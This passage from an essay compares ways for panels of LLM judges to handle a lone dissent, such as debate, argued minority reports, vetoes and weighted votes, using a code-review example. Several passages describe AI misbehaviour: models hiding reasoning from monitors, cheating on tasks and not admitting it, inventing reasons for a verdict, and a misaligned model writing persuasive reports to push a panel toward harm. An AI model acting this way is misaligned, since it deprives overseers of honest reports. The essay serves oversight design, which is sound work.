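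Debate also made a larger Qwen model do worse on easy comparisons, but on hard ones it reduced the model's inconsistency from 65% to 52%. The study measures consistency, not accuracy, although the two were closely correlated across 13 models. It also compares panels of different models with debates between copies of one model, so it can't separate the effect of debating from the effect of using a single model. The researchers gave the debaters roles to play, so the disagreement was partly assigned.

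Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Seven copies of a model gave independent verdicts, then read one another's reasoning and answered again for up to ten rounds. No copy was assigned a role or a side, so any dissent was genuine. Debate was more accurate than a majority vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six and equal in one. Most differences were small relative to the measurement uncertainty. The largest gain was about four percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of whether answers follow instructions, while Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly eight points on a set of reasoning tasks.

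Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats a majority vote if at least one member starts with the correct line of reasoning. The proof depends on assumptions that favour the truth, including that members answer independently once they share an interpretation of the question. Copies of one model often share the same errors, and the minority judges with planted beliefs show that starting with the right answer isn't always enough. The seven judges in Hu and colleagues' study converged quickly. On one benchmark, panels tended to be either all right or all wrong after two rounds of debate, so a unanimous verdict after a debate is weak evidence.

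Debate did much better on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The models discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. The share of individual models that solved the whole puzzle rose from 35% to 77% with four characters and from 23% to 45% with eight. These gains are measured from the models' first answers, so some of the improvement may come from going through the puzzle again step by step rather than from hearing objections.

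Even here, models that shared a wrong majority view usually kept it. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, moved to the right answer 34.4% of the time, and a weaker version of the same model did so in only 3.6% of cases on one team. But these rare reversals contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change. Debaters that followed arguments another model graded as good were right more than 90% of the time.

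Wu and colleagues also found that models kept a correct minority view more readily than they corrected a mistaken one. Likewise, in the three-judge panels of one model with planted beliefs, correct minority judges kept their answer about 74% of the time, while mistaken ones corrected theirs about 18% of the time. Both results may show only that models tend to stick to the answer they already have. But the two tasks differ in how easily a judge can test an argument. A puzzle solver can check whether a claim contradicts another statement, while a judge of an unfamiliar historical claim has little to go on except what the others think. For the code change, this is a reason to include in the report a test that any evaluator can run.

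The studies disagree about how much debate helps, but they agree that copies of one model tend to converge whether or not they are right, and that discussion works best when a member contributes something the others can use, such as a missing fact or a step they can verify. Similarly, Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helped people but not most models because the people lacked facts that the models mostly had already.

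It also matters whether an argument changed any model's verdict, and the models' own words can be misleading about this. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with no right answer. Models instructed to be friendly strongly agreed with one another in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet in every kind of group, more than 90% of final choices matched the models' first ones.

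Much of the disagreement in these transcripts therefore came from the instruction and had little to do with the models' positions. A judge told to be critical could fill a minority report with objections and still choose "safe", and the other judges could praise the report without changing their verdicts. A panel should record each member's verdict before and after that member reads the report, and treat what members write about their agreement separately.

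## Is an argued dissent better than a veto, a weighted vote or a second look?

A vote of "unsafe" gives the engineer nothing to check. In a written report, the fifth evaluator can name the upload function, the rarely used setting and a file that a stranger could open when it is on. The engineer can then turn the setting on, request the file and see whether the service returns it. Lone dissenters are usually wrong, but this is less of a problem when a test like this can show that a report is mistaken.

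The earlier formula shows how much this helps. On the panel of five independent evaluators, where a lone dissenter is right only 1.5% of the time, an ordinary report took 2.2 hours more than it saved. If a test lets 95% of correct reports succeed and only 2% of mistaken ones, a report saves about 0.3 hours on average, even on this panel. With the same test, a report on the panel of lenient judges, where the dissenter has a 37% chance of being right, saves about 34 hours, up from 16.

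Work on AI-written code gives this some support. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) looked for programs that pass their public tests but fail hidden ones. A panel that called every judge was right 96.2% of the time. A cheap automatic test, combined with a few LLM judges chosen for what they added to it, was right 99.0% of the time at about a quarter of the cost. But the automatic test came close to defining a correct program, and engineers won't always have one that good.

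A report also leaves a record. If the service leaks files next month, the panel can look up who predicted the leak and whether they had the right reason. Over many cases, the panel can learn whose objections deserve attention.

### Can readers tell a good dissent from a bad one?

Many objections don't come with a decisive test, so somebody has to judge the argument. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works when three models disagree. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, common sense, language and popular misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it read the other models' reasoning, answered again, and stated whether it had changed its answer and why.

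After the debate, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). A majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A reader who always knew when to side with the minority would have raised that to 84.3%.

The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to overturn the majority.

| Who decides | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
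|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| A rule based on one score for the quality of reasoning | 7 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Minority Sentinel is a statistical classifier trained on earlier splits with known answers. It uses 22 facts about each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of these facts, including a score for each side's reasoning, without knowing the right answer. Of the classifier's 48 reversals, 81.2% were correct. It still gained 1.43 points without the eight facts from GPT-4o, so most of the useful information came from how the models behaved in the debate.

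GPT-4o overturned 40% of the wrong majorities and 18% of the right ones, so a correct dissent was 2.2 times as likely to succeed as a mistaken one. Under the value formula, that ratio must be at least 2.9 for the arguments to raise accuracy when the minority is right about a quarter of the time. Minority Sentinel reached about 12.7, but only by leaving 78% of the correct minorities outvoted.

Accuracy weights missed dangers and false alarms equally, but many oversight panels shouldn't. Suppose the minority always raises the alarm and, as in the code-change example, a correct reversal saves 100 hours and a wrong one wastes ten. Over these 686 splits, GPT-4o would have saved a net 6,100 hours or so, Minority Sentinel about 3,800, and always siding with the minority about 12,400. When a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a reader who overturns too many majorities can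 do better than a cautious one.

The numbers would probably be different on a real oversight panel. The three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a newer judge might read the debates better than GPT-4o did. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain fell to 1.08 points. A board that meets a few times a year to decide on model releases will also never collect 686 past splits with known answers.

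He and colleagues treat the majority as right in 74.5% of the split cases. By subtraction, it was right in about 74% of the others, so agreement among the models apparently gave no extra assurance, which is puzzling. The models may share many blind spots. Or both sides may have been wrong on some of the multiple-choice questions that count as wins for the majority, in which case some of GPT-4o's "wrong" reversals did no harm and its loss of 1.37 points is overstated.

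The greatest worry for security reviews is that a mistaken minority can sound like an expert. Seven of the classifier's nine wrong reversals came from a benchmark of technical questions, where this can happen.

The dissent in this experiment was mostly genuine, since no model had to defend an answer chosen by the researchers. But the researchers assigned personalities, telling one model to be "skeptical of groupthink" and telling another that confident arguments could sway it. All three models had to argue, whereas a required minority report obliges only the dissenter to argue.

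### Showing the reader only the point of disagreement

A judge may do better with less to read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, break each model's reasoning into steps and merge the steps that several models share, which produces a tree that branches where the models diverge. At each branching point, the judge sees the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better branch.

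On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this branch-by-branch judge found the right answer in 65.4% of the cases where only a minority had it. An ordinary LLM judge that read the full arguments did so in 6.7%, and a model that solved the problem again from scratch did so in 34.7%. When the majority was right, the branch-by-branch judge kept the right answer 97.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the ordinary judge and 77% for the model that solved the problem again. The branch-by-branch judge also processed about 45% less text than the ordinary one.

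The improvement may come as much from training as from the shorter text, because Yang and colleagues also trained their judge on examples of right and wrong branches. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for short reports about the exact point in dispute. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, the ordinary judge already recovered 72.7% of the correct minorities, compared with 81.8% for the trained one.

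Minority Sentinel made its largest gain on GSM8K, where the majority of its three models was right on only 70.8% of the questions. Yang and colleagues found that a small open model working alone got about 91% right on the same benchmark. The Minority Sentinel test may have used unusually hard questions, or a grading method that counted some right answers as wrong.

The format is easy to copy for the code change. The four evaluators who passed it and the fifth who flagged it probably agree about most of the code. The engineer needs to see the few lines where they disagree, with a short argument from each side.

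### When a language model writes the dissent

Language models can produce a fluent objection to almost anything, and *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) uses this deliberately. Its models debate how to answer prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. In one version, a "Devil" agent rejects all answers, safe or not, and an "Angel" agent defends each one, to make the answering model reconsider. Across all versions, debate reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7% on one benchmark, and by more than 23.5% when the models could also draw on lessons from earlier debates.

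This is assigned dissent, and it can be useful to the model that receives it. But if an agent objects to safe and unsafe answers equally often, an outside reader can't learn from its objection whether an answer is safe. A panel that uses such an agent should label its report as assigned and leave its verdict out of the count. The engineer should judge the report only by whether it identifies a real fault.

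Another version of the system uses a "Socratic" agent, which asks the other agents for evidence, examples and hidden assumptions. This may be safer on a panel, because a question is harder to mistake for a vote.

A model that sincerely disagrees may still give reasons that played no part in its verdict. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening, including the need to reason in writing. According to the Chinese news summary 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, while the earlier models in the test managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when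 told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

These tests don't show how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected, as they report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the warning. In other tests, AISI found that models that cheated on a task didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

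Suppose the fifth evaluator is a model that flagged the change because the code resembled unsafe code in its training data, and then made up a reason about the upload setting. If the engineer tests that reason and finds it false, that refutes the report but is weaker evidence against the flag, since the change may still be unsafe. A panel can therefore use a report to find faults, but shouldn't assume it describes how the model reached its verdict.

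A badly aligned model could also write a persuasive report in order to win the other members over to a harmful verdict.

### Letting a few flags block the output

A minority veto doesn't require anyone to judge arguments. The case for it rests on LLM judges being lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

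Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. The 37% figure is based on these rates. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

When four flags out of 14 were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so in a batch of 1,000, this veto would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid pieces and reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. Jain and colleagues found the best threshold by trying different numbers of flags on their labelled data, so another panel would need its own labelled cases, and the rule may do slightly worse on new data.

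A veto works only if at least one judge catches the fault. The 14 judges all missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had an independent 25% chance of catching a fault, all 14 would have missed only about 2%.

About 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable, which also badly distorted the majority vote but hardly affected the veto. In estimates of what share of each model's feedback was valid, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 percentage points with the original data and 4.8 after repairs, while the veto was off by at most 2.8. A statistical correction for each judge's known leniency reduced the maximum error to 1.2 points, but this method estimates how often a model makes mistakes without showing which outputs are wrong.

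*Vibe Coding on Trial* tested a rule that let any one judge veto a piece of database code. Six open models judged 492 queries, and the researchers ran each query on ten databases to see whether it was correct. Working alone, some judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five passed far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones. The results also depended on which models were on the panel, and the study recommends small panels of strong models.

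The dissent in both studies was genuine because the judges reached their own verdicts. But no judge had to defend a flag to the rest of the panel, so none had an incentive to drop one to avoid writing a report.

### Averages and weighted votes

Some panels combine scores with an average that resists extreme values. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single faulty judge can shift a plain average by any amount. A judge may fail by giving everything the same score or by refusing to score sensitive material. Their robust average tolerates faults in up to half the panel. With 30% of the scores corrupted, three small judges whose scores were combined this way beat the best single judge, a model about 18 times as large as all three together.

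This protection also discounts dissenters who are right. In the earlier example of five safety scores, the median is 9 whether the lone 2 comes from a broken judge or from the only judge that noticed the security hole. A minority report could help tell them apart, because a judge that gives every change a 2 is unlikely to name a fault that the engineer can reproduce.

Weighting votes by confidence can give a dissenter more influence, but it helps only if more confident judges are also more accurate. It helped the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but there is less reason to trust it in models. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked three-judge panels to check claims against evidence. Judges could answer that the evidence conflicted, but the panel still chose a side on 18.7% of the 150 claims where it did. One of these claims was that face masks cause a lack of oxygen.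 The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for a long time. The panel rejected the claim outright, with an average confidence of 0.96.

A panel can weight votes by the judges' past error rates instead. With the lenient judges, a flag multiplies the odds that an output is invalid by 0.25/0.04, or 6.25, and a pass multiplies them by 0.75/0.96, or about 0.78. Cancelling one flag would therefore take more than seven passes. One flag and four passes give the 37% chance of an invalid output calculated earlier, or odds of about 0.58.

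Whether the panel should then block the change depends on how much time each mistake wastes. If a missed fault wastes 100 hours and a false alarm wastes ten, blocking is worthwhile once the odds of a fault exceed 10/100, or 0.1. The odds after one flag are 0.58, so a properly weighted vote would block the change, as a single veto does. If both mistakes wasted the same amount of time, the odds would have to exceed 1, and the change would pass.

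If the judges tend to miss the same faults, their four passes carry less information. In the extreme case where the four count as only one pass, the chance that the flag is right rises to about 55%. But weighting the votes can't make the judges' opinions independent, and the established methods that Kohli tried recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

### Sending the case to someone else

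A panel can also send disagreements to a new reviewer. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 assess each case separately. If they disagree on any label, the case goes to GPT-6 Astra. This saves money because the fourth model reads only the disputed cases, but it can't correct a mistake that all three share. Occasionally checking unanimous cases would at least show how common such mistakes are.

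In a test on attempts to get harmful answers out of models, Zhu and colleagues used an easily computed signal to decide which cases needed more judges. With an average of 2.3 judge calls per case, their estimates were nearly as good as those from all seven judges. On some other tasks, a single good judge did as well as any larger selection, and calling every judge made the estimates worse.

The new reviewer may share the panel's weaknesses, as GPT-4o probably did when it read the debates for Minority Sentinel. Asking a different question can help. Xu asked judges in a new conversation whether the evidence on a claim was seriously two-sided. The two judges that gave usable results recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side, and they seldom reported a conflict where choosing a side had been right. For the code change, the panel could therefore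 ask the new reviewer, "Can anyone open this file without permission?" instead of asking whether the change is safe.

A human reviewer is less likely to share a language model's blind spots and can call the hospital that may still use the old setting. But human review is slow and expensive, so the panel may have to choose which split votes to send.

The United Nations University has a tool for reviewing papers that combines a second look with an argument from each side. UNU's *Adjudication Logic* explains that the tool groups AI reviews by recommendation, takes the highest-scoring review from each of the two main groups and sends both to a judge. In one example, two reviews recommend "revise and resubmit" (scoring 64 and 62) and one recommends rejection (scoring 40.4). The judge compares the higher-scoring "revise and resubmit" review with the rejection, so the dissenting review gets the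 same space as the majority.

How the tool chooses these "champions" may work against the dissenters. In both of UNU's examples, every review that recommends rejection has a lower score than every review that recommends revision, so the scores may measure how good the paper is. If they do, the highest-scoring rejection is the mildest one, and may also make the weakest case for rejecting the paper. A panel that copies this design should choose champions by the quality of their evidence, or let each side pick its own. UNU does not report how often the judge decides correctly.

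### The code change under each rule

The comparison uses the earlier example of five independent, lenient judges, who now review 1,000 code changes, of which 200 are unsafe. As before, a missed fault takes up 100 hours and a false alarm takes up ten.

The comparison also uses some invented numbers. An ordinary report takes an hour to write and read, and overturns half of the wrong majority decisions and a fifth of the right ones. A tested report, whose claims the engineer checks directly, takes two hours and overturns 95% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. The fresh reviewer takes two hours and is right 80% of the time. Only members who flag a change have to write a report.

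| Rule | Unsafe changes missed | False alarms | Extra reading | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 179 | fewer than 1 | none | 17,900 |
| Two flags block the change | 127 | 12 | none | 12,800 |
| Ordinary report for every outvoted flag | 113 | 30 | reports on 279 changes | 11,900 |
| Fresh reviewer for every split | 78 | 30 | 300 full reviews | 8,700 |
| One flag blocks the change | 47 | 148 | none | 6,200 |
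| Tested report for every outvoted flag | 54 | 3 | reports and tests on 279 changes | 6,000 |

With these numbers, an ordinary written report does much better than a majority vote but much worse than a single veto. Each false alarm would have to take up about 58 hours, rather than ten, before the ordinary report did better than the veto. The tested report does about as well as the veto overall and causes three false alarms instead of 148.

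The change that only the fifth evaluator flagged passes under a majority vote, a median score or a two-flag veto, but a one-flag veto or a vote weighted by error rates blocks it. If votes are weighted by confidence, the outcome depends on how sure the fifth evaluator sounds. A minority report or a fresh review leaves the decision to somebody who can look at the code again.

The ranking depends heavily on who sits on the panel. If five independent evaluators are each right 80% of the time on safe and unsafe changes alike, letting any one of them veto a change would block about two thirds of safe changes, because at least one would usually raise a false alarm. Shared blind spots would make every rule in the table less effective, since more unsafe changes would get through without anyone flagging them.

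A panel can also combine these rules. The fifth evaluator's flag could pause the change for a day while the engineer runs the test described in the report. If the test exposes the file, the change stays blocked. Otherwise the majority's verdict stands, unless another reviewer thinks the flag may be right for a different reason. None of the studies described here tested this combination.

### Which design choices have been tested?

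The evidence for sealing first votes is fairly good. Experiments by Dalkey and by Mansuri and colleagues suggest that first answers contain useful information that can disappear once members see what the others think. A panel keeps that information if it records the first votes. The claim that sealing them would stop evaluators from dropping a flag to avoid writing a report is an inference.

The evidence for giving both sides equal space is more indirect. Carro and colleagues found that people judged better after a two-sided debate, but not after hearing one adviser. The branch-by-branch judge also received short extracts from both sides, although its training may explain much of its success. No experiment has compared a minority report alone with one paired with a majority reply of the same length.

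In the experiments with online workers and with panels of code judges, evidence that the reader could check seemed to help on tasks with clear rules. A minority report that includes a test would probably help too, but the 95% and 2% in the comparison are guesses. Many disputes about whether to release a model have no such test.

An outside reader is the least certain of the four choices. GPT-4o made its panel less accurate when it judged the debates, while a trained classifier and a trained judge made theirs more accurate. All three were tested on questions with known answers. No one has tested how well an engineer or a release board would judge a required minority report.
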